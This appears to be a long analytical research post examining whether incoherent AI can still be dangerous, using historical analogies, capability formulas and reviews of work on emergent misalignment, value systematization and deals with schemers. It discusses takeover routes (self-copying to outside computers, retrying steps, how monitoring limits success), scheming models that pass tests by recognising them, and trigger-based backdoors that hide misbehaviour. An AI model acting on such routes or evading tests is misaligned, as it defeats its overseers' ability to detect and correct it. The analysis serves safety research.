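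This is a good objection to any argument that infers an AI's ability to take over the world directly from one person's broken resolutions. But it doesn't show that incoherent agents can't dominate, because humanity as a whole is incoherent too, and small areas of order within it were enough for it to dominate. Countries arm themselves against each other, and governments pay to reduce carbon emissions while subsidising fuel. A logging company needs enough internal order to cut and sell timber, but it doesn't need to agree with the rest of humanity about what forests are for.

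People also had large effects on other animals long before they had auditors or appeal courts. Many of the largest mammals in Australia and the Americas disappeared in the millennia after humans arrived. Researchers still disagree about the relative roles of hunting and changes in climate, but most attribute a substantial part of the losses to people. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that the biomass of wild land mammals is now about one-seventh of what it was before these extinctions. The hunters weren't isolated individuals, since they had language and skills passed down to them, but nothing suggests they were carrying out a plan that lasted thousands of years.

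An AI may be able to use the methods that made messy individuals powerful. It learns from the written record that humans took millennia to produce, and many copies can work on a problem together. Sohl-Dickstein says that if organisations are smarter or more coherent than individuals, developers should perhaps focus on frameworks that let many models cooperate rather than on making each model more powerful.

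This may not work as well for AI as it has for people. Human colleagues often catch each other's mistakes because they have different training and temperaments, but copies of one model may misread a contract in the same way and then approve each other's work. Random mistakes are easier to catch, since another copy is unlikely to make the same one. So if an AI's incoherence consisted mostly of random slips, a group of copies might correct much of it, but they would find it harder to correct a conflict between goals that was present in every copy.

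### Weaker parties that made the stronger one

AI developers have control over their models that gorillas never had over humans, and this seems the most important difference between the two cases. Developers design a model and choose what it learns and what it can access, including tools. They can also test it for dangerous tendencies, retrain it when it misbehaves, and switch it off.

An incoherent agent is safer to live beside when someone can use the delays its incoherence causes. When a group of humans squabbled for a century before clearing a forest, the gorillas there gained a century but could do nothing with it. But if an AI starts to gather power and then loses track of what it is doing, its developers may notice and restrict it.

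However, most of the protection then comes from supervision. The gorilla example still counts against relaxing supervision on the grounds that the AI is too disorganised to be dangerous. The advantage also shrinks if people come to depend on the system they supervise. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to work without its software can't easily switch it off, however erratic it becomes.

Some stronger parties in history did answer to a supervisor. England chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade. Over the next two and a half centuries, the Company acquired an army, collected taxes and came to rule much of India. Its aims changed, and its officers in India often acted against the wishes of people in London. In 1784, Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's wishes, honour and policy, but the conquests continued. The British government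 took over rule from the Company in 1858, after a large rebellion.

The East India Company shows that an actor can gain enormous power without aiming for it from the start, and despite its supervisors' objections. It also shows that supervisors may still keep final control, since Parliament could change or end the Company's charter. The comparison with AI is loose, because many people in Britain profited from the Company and had little reason to stop it. Indians, who had the most to lose, did not supervise it.

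The Spanish conquest of Mexico is closer to a direct contest, because both sides could plan and fight. The conquerors were badly divided. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent soldiers to arrest Hernán Cortés, who left the Aztec capital to fight them. While he was away, his deputy massacred people at a festival, which provoked an uprising that drove the Spaniards out of the city with heavy losses. Cortés still took the city the following year, with the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

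Those allies are a reason not to treat the story as proof that disorder is harmless. Cortés won partly because he could exploit divisions on the other side. Francisco Pizarro also arrived in Peru when the Inca Empire was weak from civil war. Internal conflict badly hurt the losers in both cases. The winners had internal conflicts too, but they had other advantages that made up for them.

### Limits that evolution may have set

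Evolution may have limited how much humans sabotage themselves. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain some of the coherence of living things, since an increase in intelligence persists only if individuals use it to increase their fitness. A clever human ancestor who was too distracted to find food or look after children would have left few descendants.

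AI models don't have this history, so they could turn out to be much less coherent than people, which would considerably weaken the counterexample. It shows only that an agent can dominate with as much disorder as humans have, and a superintelligence might have ten times as much. The example also involves a selection effect, because we are looking at the species that succeeded. A species that was equally clever but too disorganised to use its intelligence would have left little for anyone to notice.

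Sohl-Dickstein qualifies his own suggestion by noting that evolution doesn't necessarily select for coherence. It produced the peacock's tail, so it may limit disorder only loosely.

Modern humans existed for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and they have gained most of their power over other species since then. Evolution had very little time to adapt them to running mines, banks and power stations. If evolution limits human disorder, it does so mainly through general abilities, such as learning from mistakes and returning to a task after an interruption, that turned out to be useful in circumstances their ancestors never faced.

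AI developers select for some of the same abilities, because customers have little use for a model that can't finish a job. This selection is deliberate and fast, but it acts on the tasks that developers test, and a model could be orderly on those and chaotic elsewhere. Human instincts similarly worked well enough on the savannah but work less well at a slot machine. We can reasonably expect useful AI to have some limits on its disorder, but we can't infer from the human example where they will be.

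### What the example can establish

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that an agent with conflicting and changing goals can't come to dominate others. The differences between humans and AI don't weaken this counterexample, because the claim is about any incoherent agent.

Most people who find incoherence reassuring could retreat to the claim that a less coherent AI is less likely to take over than an equally capable but more coherent one. Human dominance doesn't refute this, since people would presumably be even more powerful if they stopped undermining themselves. The Inca civil war, if anything, supports it. Sohl-Dickstein describes the capability an agent can apply to a goal as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, so both sides could be partly right.

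The example also doesn't show that a superintelligence would take over in the way the standard argument describes. Humans came to dominate gorillas without pursuing one goal over many generations. They cleared land, hunted and built roads for many separate reasons, and gorilla numbers fell as a result. Sohl-Dickstein could accept all this and still be right that superhuman pursuit of a single misaligned goal is unlikely.

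But being right about that would be little comfort to someone in the gorillas' position. Another reader of his post suggested asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. This reader's examples were helicopters and roads, which almost certainly wouldn't exist if nobody had tried to build them. People who cooperate long enough to finish a road through a forest will shrink the forest, even if they disagree about everything else.

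## How much disorder greater capability can absorb

An agent that wastes much of its effort can still achieve more than one that wastes little, if its total effort is large enough. The danger from a disorganised AI therefore depends on how fast its disorder grows compared with its abilities. Sohl-Dickstein includes this point in a list of ways his conclusion could mislead, writing that more intelligent agents may be less coherent and yet more effective at getting what they want.

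### Effective capability

His formula for this is a simple product:

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

An agent's total capability is everything it could do if all its parts worked toward the same goal. Its effective capability is the amount it can apply to a goal, which is its total capability multiplied by the fraction that is coherent. Sohl-Dickstein expects total capability to rise with intelligence and the coherent fraction to fall. If total capability rises quickly enough, effective capability still rises.

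Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a total capability of 100 and applies 60 per cent of it coherently, for an effective capability of 60. An AI with a total capability of 1,000 that applies only 20 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 200, more than three times humanity's, despite being a third as coherent. Its effective capability would fall below humanity's only if it wasted more than 94 per cent of its total capability.

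When total capability doubles, effective capability falls only if the coherent fraction more than halves. Sohl-Dickstein's survey can't show whether coherence falls that fast, because his raters only ranked things by coherence and didn't estimate how much more coherent one was than another.

The fraction can also fall without any loss of effectiveness. A LessWrong commenter compared a person who leaves a window open while the heater is running with a thermostat. The person looks disorganised because they could have closed the window, but nobody blames the thermostat. The commenter argued that as an agent becomes more intelligent, its best possible performance grows faster than its typical performance. Gwern, who wrote the amoeba parody, made the related point that an amoeba has so few choices that even a perfect one couldn't do much better than a real one.

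### Replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments

The first commenter under Sohl-Dickstein's post suggested replacing the word "intelligence" in the classic arguments about AI risk with "general competence factor", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. The commenter thought the arguments could then survive Sohl-Dickstein's objection.

With that change, the standard argument is that developers will build machines as competent as the most competent humans, and later far more competent ones. The step he doubted becomes much easier to accept, because a machine with superhuman competence must already be coherent enough to use its intelligence. The commenter added that developers already train for competence by rewarding models for getting things done.

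This is a good reply, but it makes the earlier steps harder to defend. A forecast of superhuman intelligence based on rising scores on short exam questions isn't yet a forecast of superhuman competence, because answering a short question takes little coherence. Sohl-Dickstein could accept the substitution and still doubt that the product will rise as fast as the scores. He could also point out that being competent at many separate tasks isn't the same as pursuing one goal across all of them.

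The commenter was planning for AIs that are about as messy as humans, at least at first, and rejected the claim that most work on AI risk assumes anything else. They hoped that people could use such AIs to end the most dangerous period.

### Effort that undoes other effort

The product formula treats the incoherent part of an agent's capability as idle. But as the example of the two subsidies showed, conflicting goals can make one part of an agent undo what another part has done. A better formula subtracts that part:

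effective capability = total capability × (fraction that helps − fraction that undoes)

Suppose the AI with a total capability of 1,000 applies 20% of it to a goal and 15% to things that undo its progress, and wastes the rest. Its effective capability is then 50, which is less than humanity's 60 if the 60 already allows for the ways people undo each other's work.

This strongly supports the reassuring view. If the two fractions are equal, effective capability is zero, and multiplying total capability by a thousand leaves it at zero. Undoing work also often takes less effort than doing it. Extra capability can therefore make up for almost any amount of idleness, but not for a conflict that grows along with it.

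However, the parts of a large system don't all have to be in conflict. Another commenter expected a superintelligence to have enough spare capacity to run several coherent threads alongside its more exploratory ones. In the invented numbers, a thread that coherently used 7 per cent of the AI's total capability would reach 70 and overtake humanity on its own, but only if the rest of the system did not interfere with it.

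A system with low effective capability can still harm people. If one part of it dams a river and another part tears the dam down, the system has achieved nothing, but the people downstream have had a drought and then a flood.

### Plans in which every step must succeed

Neither formula holds for long plans in which a single failure ruins the whole plan. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a plan of 500 steps about 0.7 per cent.

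An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would almost never finish the longer plan, even though it seems highly coherent and the product formula would take only about 1 per cent off its capability. Extra speed or knowledge would help only if it made individual steps more reliable or helped the agent recover from mistakes.

An agent that can repair its errors is much more likely to succeed. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of them before they do damage, only one step in 1,000 fails for good, and the 500-step plan succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. But with the same repairs, a plan of 5,000 steps succeeds only about 0.7 per cent of the time. To keep the same chance of success on a plan ten times as long, an agent has to cut its rate of unrepaired errors to about a tenth.

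Checking works well against slips but much less well against changes of goal, because an agent that has stopped wanting the result won't regard its change of mind as an error to repair. An agent that never slips but has a 1 in 500 chance of abandoning its goal at each step will finish a 500-step plan about 37 per cent of the time, however carefully it checks its work.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which may be badly wrong. A model might make no errors in nine runs out of ten, but become confused in the tenth and get one step in ten wrong. Its average error rate would still be 1 per cent, yet it would finish the 500-step plan about 90 per cent of the time. The average error rate alone therefore doesn't show how often an agent will finish a long plan, which is one reason it matters whether errors cluster within a single transcript.

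A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* described how an AI could be better than most people at most tasks and still fail at long ones. Its developers might teach it to solve problems in every field but not to break an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones, so it could not carry a long chain of reasoning to a new solution. The commenter thought this possibility hardly mattered, because AI companies are deliberately training for the missing skill.

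### Which dangers disorder reduces

Disorder protects best against a long, secret plan that fails as soon as anyone notices it. It protects far less when an agent can try again. An agent with a 0.7 per cent chance of completing a plan has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. For example, someone trying to guess a password may be able to make thousands of wrong guesses without consequence before finding the right one.

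The agent does better still if it can repeat a failed step without starting again. If each attempt at a step has a 99 per cent chance of success, it would finish a 500-step plan in about 505 attempts on average. It has to notice that a step failed, but this is often easy in software because a program that doesn't run usually produces an error message.

How much an AI's disorder protects people depends partly on whether its copies share the same faults. Running many copies makes it easy to repeat an attempt. If errors are random, some copy is likely to avoid them, so they offer little protection. But if every copy has the same flaw and fails at the same step, 100 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

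In a real attempt to gain power, an AI could retry some steps but not others. If it failed to earn money in one way, it could try another, but it might not get a second chance after someone caught it copying itself to an outside computer. Suppose it can retry all but 20 of its 500 steps as often as it needs to. If it has a 99 per cent chance of getting each of those 20 right, its chance of overall success is about 82 per cent. If closer monitoring raised the number of steps it can't retry to 200, that chance would fall to about 13 per cent. An AI's disorder therefore protects people much more when they are watching it and can act on what they see.

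An AI's incoherence protects people least against harm that nobody intends. Data centres use electricity and cooling water whether or not the programs running in them serve a consistent goal. Side effects like these depend more on how much a system does than on how much of that activity is useful to it. In the invented numbers, the AI has about three times humanity's effective capability but ten times humanity's total capability, so its side effects could be closer to ten times as large as humanity's.

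### Who has to supply the numbers

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post. The amoeba parody attacked the premise that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one. But gwern also considered that Sohl-Dickstein's defenders could instead claim that if a powerful agent is less coherent, it is less likely to harm a weaker one than the difference in power suggests.

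gwern found this much harder to argue for, because its defenders would have to say how much less likely. They would need to show how fast incoherence must grow to more than cancel the growth in power, and how anyone could measure that. The product formula answers the first part in principle, since the coherent fraction must shrink by a larger factor than total capability grows. Nobody has shown that it does.

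gwern also doubted that anyone could estimate an agent's power without already counting its incoherence. A chess player's rating, for example, comes from the results of real games, including the ones the player threw away through carelessness. It would be a mistake to lower the rating again because the player is careless. In the same way, an estimate of an AI's power that comes from what it has actually achieved already includes the effort it wasted.

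Lauro Langosco, whose remark about influence Kraus quoted in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested avoiding this problem by asking about capability instead of intelligence. He defined capability as how good something is at going out into the world and getting more of what it wants. Capability in this sense is already close to effective capability, so it doesn't need to be discounted for incoherence.

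Gwern suggested that estimating an agent's total capability separately might require inventing a perfectly coherent version of the agent and running it. But if that were possible, the agent would have a strong incentive to replace itself with that version. This seems slightly too pessimistic, because researchers can give a model the same problem 100 times and compare its best answer with its typical one. A large gap shows that the model has abilities it doesn't reliably use, although its best answer may sometimes be luck.

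gwern's other argument was that disorder can shrink in relative terms while the worst outcomes get worse, as they do for an insurance company. Suppose the loss on each policy typically varies by £1,000, independently of the others. With 100 policies, the total typically varies by £10,000, or £100 per policy. With 10,000 policies, it varies by £100,000, which is only £10 per policy. The larger company is more predictable for its size but can lose far more money. A more powerful agent's mistakes may likewise become rarer and more destructive at the same time.

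gwern concluded that someone who merely says incoherence lowers the risk by some unknown amount has claimed basically nothing. That is harsh, since knowing the direction of an effect is worth something, and gwern's own view that the differences in power are extreme enough to swamp it doesn't come with numbers either. But the two sides want different things from the missing numbers. Sohl-Dickstein advises people to worry less about a particular route to extinction, and that advice needs an effect large enough to matter. A critic who wants people to remain cautious needs only to show that it could be small.

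### Why an agent might not repair itself

A participant in the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* suggested that a very capable agent may not always find it worthwhile to get rid of its incoherence, even if that incoherence is wasteful. An agent has limited resources, and it may gain more by pursuing its goals as it is than by making itself coherent first, as long as it can limit the damage. For example, a forgetful person can write a shopping list without improving their memory.

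Suppose an agent has 1,000 hours of work ahead of it and wastes 20 per cent of its time. It could spend 300 hours on repairs that would reduce the waste to 5 per cent. Without the repairs, it gets 800 useful hours. With them, it gets 95 per cent of the remaining 700 hours, or 665. An agent with 10,000 hours should make the repairs, because they would raise its useful hours from 8,000 to 9,215. The two choices are equal at 1,900 hours.

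The participant noted that agents with more open-ended goals have more reason to make themselves more coherent early, as a kind of capital investment. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible for as long as possible would be like the agent with 10,000 hours, while one with small, short-term goals might reasonably stay incoherent.

This makes visible disorder less reliable evidence that an agent is weak. An agent that is smarter but less coherent than another could still have enough of an advantage to disempower it permanently, without fixing any of its own incoherence. The participant went further, hypothesizing without clear evidence that small gains in intelligence may often make up for large losses of coherence.

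The suggestion that greater capability can absorb disorder is most convincing for ordinary slips, whose harm an agent can estimate and limit. It is less convincing for conflicting goals, because the part of the agent that decides whether to make repairs may have a stake in the conflict. That part may reject a repair that would remove its own goal, even if the agent as a whole would work better.

### What measurements would settle the trade-off

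Sohl-Dickstein thought researchers could and should settle the matter by measuring effective capability in experiments. He also said that finding a good empirical measure of coherence would itself be a major research contribution, and Kraus agreed.

The later measurements by Hägele and colleagues address a different question, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not a measure of how many errors it makes. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Over 99 per cent of its error comes from variance, so it scores as extremely incoherent even though it is rarely far wrong. A model could therefore become more reliable every year while its incoherence score got worse.

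A more direct test would follow several generations of models. Researchers could estimate each model's total capability from its best answers to short problems, then give it long tasks under two sets of rules, one that lets it retry anything that fails and one that ends the run at the first unrepaired error. Teams of people would do the same tasks under the same rules, to show how much disorder people already succeed despite.

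The reassuring argument depends on disorder cancelling out the extra ability of newer models. This would be happening if those models improved on the short problems but not on the unforgiving tasks. If they improved on both, greater capability would be making up for the disorder, at least over the range tested. Existing measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish are a start on testing this. Researchers should also record how often a model undoes its own earlier work, because extra capability can't overcome that kind of disorder.

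Testing whether a model keeps a goal would be harder. In most tests, researchers supply the goal, and the model can see its instructions throughout. To take over in pursuit of a misaligned goal, an AI would have to keep a goal that nobody had given it while working on other things for months. A model could do very well at long tasks and still lack that persistence.

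## The case that incoherence makes alignment harder and accidents worse

The commenter who was not reassured by self-sabotage added that if AI does turn out to be incoherent, that "makes alignment even harder", but didn't explain why. There are several possible arguments, but only some concern alignment itself. Others show only that an incoherent AI's failures would do more damage or be harder to predict.

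Whether incoherence makes alignment harder also depends on what an erratic AI is compared with. It is harder to align than an AI that steadily pursues whatever goal its developers give it. But people who find incoherence reassuring are comparing it with an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and an erratic AI could be much worse than the first kind and still better than the second.

### Nothing stable to align or check

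Nate Soares of MIRI gave one reason in *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023). He expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no distinct goal that the rest of the mind serves. In his view, most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to aim at anything at all, and choosing the target is a smaller part. Soares is among the researchers most worried about superintelligence, yet he pictures early AI in nearly the same way as Sohl-Dickstein, who wrote that most work on misalignment assumes smart AI won't be a hot mess.

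Soares discusses the "diamond maximizer" problem of how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, so the hard part is making a mind care about it consistently. People often suggest training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. Soares thinks this misses the point, because the AI's parts would still be mismatched and nobody would know how it would develop.

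Hägele and colleagues make a mathematical claim that seems to support him. They write that systems that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random would almost never be one. Systems that optimise the objective their developers intended must be rarer still. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* quotes a reply from the language model Claude that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and that developers don't pick systems at random.

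That is a good reply to the mathematical claim, because training can clearly find very rare kinds of system. But developers have billions of grammatical sentences to train on, and far fewer reliable examples of what they would want an AI to do in a situation nobody has met before. Training may therefore produce fluent English much more easily than a steady commitment to the intended goal.

Checking an AI is also harder if it has no stable goal. If testers run an AI n times and see no serious failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 3/n of such runs. At that confidence, they need about 3,000 clean runs to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and about 300,000 to show that it fails less than once in 100,000. These figures apply only to situations like those tested, and if an AI's aims depend on its circumstances, good conduct in one setting is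 weak evidence about its conduct in another.

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) produced an artificial example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. On a selected set of questions, it did so about a fifth of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular trigger. Its other bad behaviour also appeared mostly with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a mostly well-behaved model.

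However, statistical testing can be much less reliable when an AI has a steady wrong goal. It works badly against scheming, because a scheming AI may pass 300,000 runs only by recognising that it is being tested. It works fairly well against random error, since an AI that lapses at random can't hold back its lapses until testing is over. Testing also works badly against aims that depend on circumstances, even when the AI isn't hiding anything.

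An AI without a settled goal may also be easier to correct, because it usually has less reason to resist changes than an agent that maximises one goal. Some researchers would therefore leave gaps in an AI's preferences. But developers still need to know what a correction has done. An AI that accepts every correction and then behaves unpredictably is harder to align than one that keeps what it has learned.

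### Conflicts that the AI settles later

An incoherent AI may later reflect on its conflicting aims and reconcile them. Its behaviour would then depend on how it reconciled them, which its developers may have no influence over.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, described one way this could happen in *Value systematization* (2023). He defined value systematization as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This lets them settle questions that their old intuitions left open, but it also leads them to accept some conclusions that most people reject.

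Ngo expects advanced AIs to acquire a mixture of values early in training. Users will approve of some, such as honesty, and will approve of others, such as curiosity or getting access to more tools, only in certain contexts. They will also reward some bad values by mistake, such as stockpiling resources. He thinks the AIs' behaviour would be broadly acceptable at this stage, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of their values. He worries that the AIs might later combine curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling into the single broad value of gaining power over the world.

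The combination could also turn out well. An AI that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what a human would have wanted in some idealised setting. But people would find the outcome hard to predict or detect. Even an AI that settled conflicts simply by ranking its values could rank five of them in 120 ways. Perhaps most of the rankings would be harmless, but the developers wouldn't have chosen the one it settled on.

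Developers might also discover an AI's values too late to correct them. Ngo suggests that an AI may not reconcile its values until it meets an unfamiliar situation, and he compares it to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Soares describes a similar problem. Early on, the AI has no clear goal for developers to correct, and once it has become a coherent superintelligence, it won't let them change the goal it has.

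Ngo gives several reasons for doubting that this would go very far. People have a strong urge to systematise their moral values but hardly ever systematise their taste in food. Agents also tend to preserve the values they already have, which he calls conservatism. He expects AIs to be more conservative than humans, because human brains have less capacity and less data and so need simplicity more. Values can also become narrower. An AI that valued resources in general might come to value only money if money were the only resource in its later training. Ngo thinks such narrowing could even remove a misaligned goal that rarely affected the AI's behaviour.

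Others have doubted that the conflicts need settling. One reader asked Ngo why an agent shouldn't go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people do all the time. PabloAMC, commenting on *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Soares's essay, asked why a superintelligence would settle on one goal when humans seem to remain uncertain about theirs.

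The evidence for this mechanism is thin. When Ngo wrote the essay, he knew of no AI that had done the equivalent with its high-level beliefs, so he relied mainly on comparisons with people. But if it does happen, it makes alignment harder, because developers would need to get the AI's present behaviour right and also influence how it later changes its mind. This is an odd argument against incoherence, though, because in Ngo's account the mixture of values keeps the AI's behaviour acceptable at first. The danger comes when the mixture ends, so people who rely on an AI's incoherence would need a reason to think it will last.

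### Threats, bargains and delegated research

People often deal with others whose goals they don't share by threatening penalties or offering payment. These methods work best when people can predict how the other party will respond.

Suppose an AI would gain G by breaking a rule and lose L if its supervisors caught it, with probability q of being caught. A consistent agent obeys whenever q × L is greater than G, so its supervisors can make it obey by watching more closely or raising the penalty. But if the AI acts without weighing the consequences 5 per cent of the time, a larger penalty makes no difference on those occasions. The economist Thomas Schelling similarly observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that when people have a reputation for frequent lapses of self-control, threats to punish them can be useless.

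Incoherence also weakens bargains with AIs. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, discusses paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment or do useful safety work while they are still too weak to take over. Such a deal works only if the AI still wants the payment when it arrives. If one copy of a model agreed to the deal and the next copy wanted something else, the developers would have gained very little.

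But threats and bargains matter most for an AI that forms its own plans, since developers don't need to deter an AI from a plan it would never form. Developers can also make deals with an unreliable AI in small steps, just as a shop can ask an unreliable customer for cash. The harder case is an AI that is coherent enough to seek power for a few weeks but not coherent enough to keep an agreement about it. Developers would then have to rely on restricting what it could do.

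Delegation is probably more important, because AI companies hope that AI will do much of the work of aligning its successors. John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that the main danger from early powerful AI is that developers will ask it how to align a stronger one and act on an answer that looks right but isn't. He thinks scheming is a less likely danger.

Reviewers can catch some bad answers, but their approval is less reliable when the AI they are checking is a poor assistant. Suppose an AI produces 100 proposals for making a stronger system safe, and only five are sound. Reviewers approve 90 per cent of the sound proposals and mistakenly approve 20 per cent of the unsound ones. They will approve about 4.5 sound proposals and 19 unsound ones, so fewer than one in five of the approved proposals will be sound. If half of the AI's proposals had been sound,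 about 82 per cent of those the same reviewers approved would have been sound.

Researchers can improve these odds when the errors are random. They can ask the same question many times and average the answers, which removes much of a model's inconsistency, or run an experiment that would expose a mistake. A computer can check a formal proof however unreliable its author is. An AI that consistently wanted the research to fail would be a worse assistant, because it would look for the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. But an AI can mislead a researcher who can't tell good work from bad even if it doesn't want anything, so unreliability does make alignment harder for developers who plan to rely on AI assistants.

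### Rare errors and wide reach

Failures too rare for testers or small-scale users to notice can become common in wide use. Suppose an AI makes one serious error per 100,000 consequential actions, independently and at random. A company that uses it for 10,000 such actions a year should expect 0.1 serious errors, so it will probably see none. If the AI takes 10 million such actions a year across all its users, it will make about 100 serious errors on average. To bring that number down to 0.1, its developers would have to make it a thousand times more reliable.

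A few of those errors may be far worse than the rest. If one serious error in 1,000 is catastrophic, the popular AI has about a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one over ten years.

gwern's comparison with a growing insurance company also applies here. The figures in the last section assumed that the policies were independent, so that the total for 10,000 policies typically varied by only £100,000. If all the policies went wrong together, as they might in a hurricane, the figure would be £10 million. Copies of one AI model may be more like houses on the same coast than like unrelated policies, because they share the same flaws.

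Wide use mainly makes the total harm larger. This argument doesn't show that it also makes alignment harder, since the developers' task is the same at 10,000 actions as at 10 million. The harm can even stay predictable. If the errors are independent, the popular AI will usually make between 80 and 120 serious ones a year, and its users can set aside money for them, as insurers do for car crashes. But the worst cases are hard to insure because they are rare and because one fault may affect everyone at once.

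Random error also has an advantage over a steady fault, and the advantage grows with the number of actions. A robot that tries to walk in a straight line but strays one centimetre to the left or right at random with each step will typically be about a metre from the line after 10,000 steps, because most of the errors cancel. A robot that always strays one centimetre to the left will be 100 metres away. In general, the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps when the errors are random, and in proportion to the number of steps when they are steady. An AI with a steady wrong goal could likewise put all 10 million of its actions towards that goal.

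The comparison with the robot holds only when one error can cancel another. A step to the right makes up for a step to the left, but careful work on Tuesday doesn't undo the harm to a patient given the wrong drug on Monday. Hägele and colleagues write that variance typically accumulates over a run unless something actively corrects it, and irreversible actions leave little room for correction. The comparison is therefore reassuring about drafts and calculations, but much less so about surgery, payments and power stations.

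### Harm to people outside the plan

An agent that ruins its own plans may hurt other people as well. This applies especially to agents that control something dangerous.

On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and then more. The screens cleared, but soon showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Satellites and radars showed no attack. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the episode later that year in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Engineers traced the false alarm to a faulty chip, reportedly costing 46 cents, that put twos where messages should have had zeros.

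The United States had built the warning system to help prevent a nuclear attack, but a fault in it moved the country slightly closer to starting a nuclear war. Such a war would also have killed people in countries with no part in the dispute, and it could have done so without anyone consistently wanting to harm them.

But the episode also shows why erratic failures can be easier to survive. The numbers on the screens followed no sensible pattern, and officers could compare them with independent sensors, so they doubted the warning within minutes. A system trying to start a war would have tried to make the attack look believable. How close the world came to disaster is therefore debatable. The officers were also protected by having time to think, and a faster automatic response would have removed much of that time.

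An agent's mistakes can also harm mainly the agent itself. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but no one acted on them. The eighth server then began sending unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Some of the traders on the other side profited, and Knight soon had to sell itself to a competitor.

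The difference between these cases came from how much damage each agent could do and had little to do with how coherent it was. Knight could lose only what it had and could borrow, while the United States had enough nuclear weapons to kill people all over the world. A superintelligence could have far more influence over its surroundings than either. One commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* agreed that the first superintelligence may be quite incoherent but still expected it to be disastrous. The commenter compared humanity to an ant colony and argued that if a far more capable neighbour has even some opinions about what things should be like, the ants' opinions stop mattering.

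That argument goes beyond accidents, because it assumes that the AI acts on its opinions effectively. The nuclear example supports the narrower conclusion that a powerful agent's mistakes can endanger people who have nothing to do with its goals. This makes accidents worse without making alignment harder. People can reduce the danger without aligning the AI, by keeping it away from dangerous equipment or making it wait for a person's approval.

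### Whether accidents stay small

Sohl-Dickstein's comparison with industrial accidents is comforting partly because most such accidents are local. If a factory burns down, people can rebuild it. Sociologists who study accidents disagree about how far anyone can rely on the damage staying local.

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two features of a system make some serious accidents unavoidable. One is complexity that lets small failures interact in ways the operators didn't expect and can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where each process sets off the next with so little slack that people have no time to step in. In a system with both features, extra safety devices may add to the danger, because they give the parts more ways to interact.

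His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

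Andrew Hopkins disputed this interpretation in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). He argued that ordinary management failures, such as not acting on earlier warnings, explained the accident. If Hopkins is right, better management could have prevented it, and Perrow overstated how inevitable such accidents are.

But neither view implies that accidents in tightly coupled systems stay small. Perrow's theory concerns how failures spread through a system, but the harm also depends on what the system contains and who is nearby. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building. The pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had no such protection, and in December 1984 it leaked gas that killed thousands of people in the surrounding neighbourhoods. Many of its safety devices were broken or switched off, which fits Hopkins's emphasis on management.

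A single AI agent with limited access may be only loosely coupled to other systems. Its owner can stop it, restore a backup and try again. Many agents that trade with each other and act on each other's messages would be closer to the systems Perrow worried about. For example, one company's purchasing agent might wrongly cancel an order, a supplier's agent might cut production in response, and a bank's agent might then refuse the supplier a loan, all before any person had read the cancellation.

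This gives some substance to Sohl-Dickstein's later worry about losing control of a collection of hot messes. The worry is consistent with his view that a single misaligned AI is unlikely to take over, because people can lose control of many systems without any of them seeking control, especially if they depend on the systems too much to switch them off. Alignment also becomes harder, because developers could align each agent reasonably well by itself and still get bad results from the group.

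### Learning from visible failures

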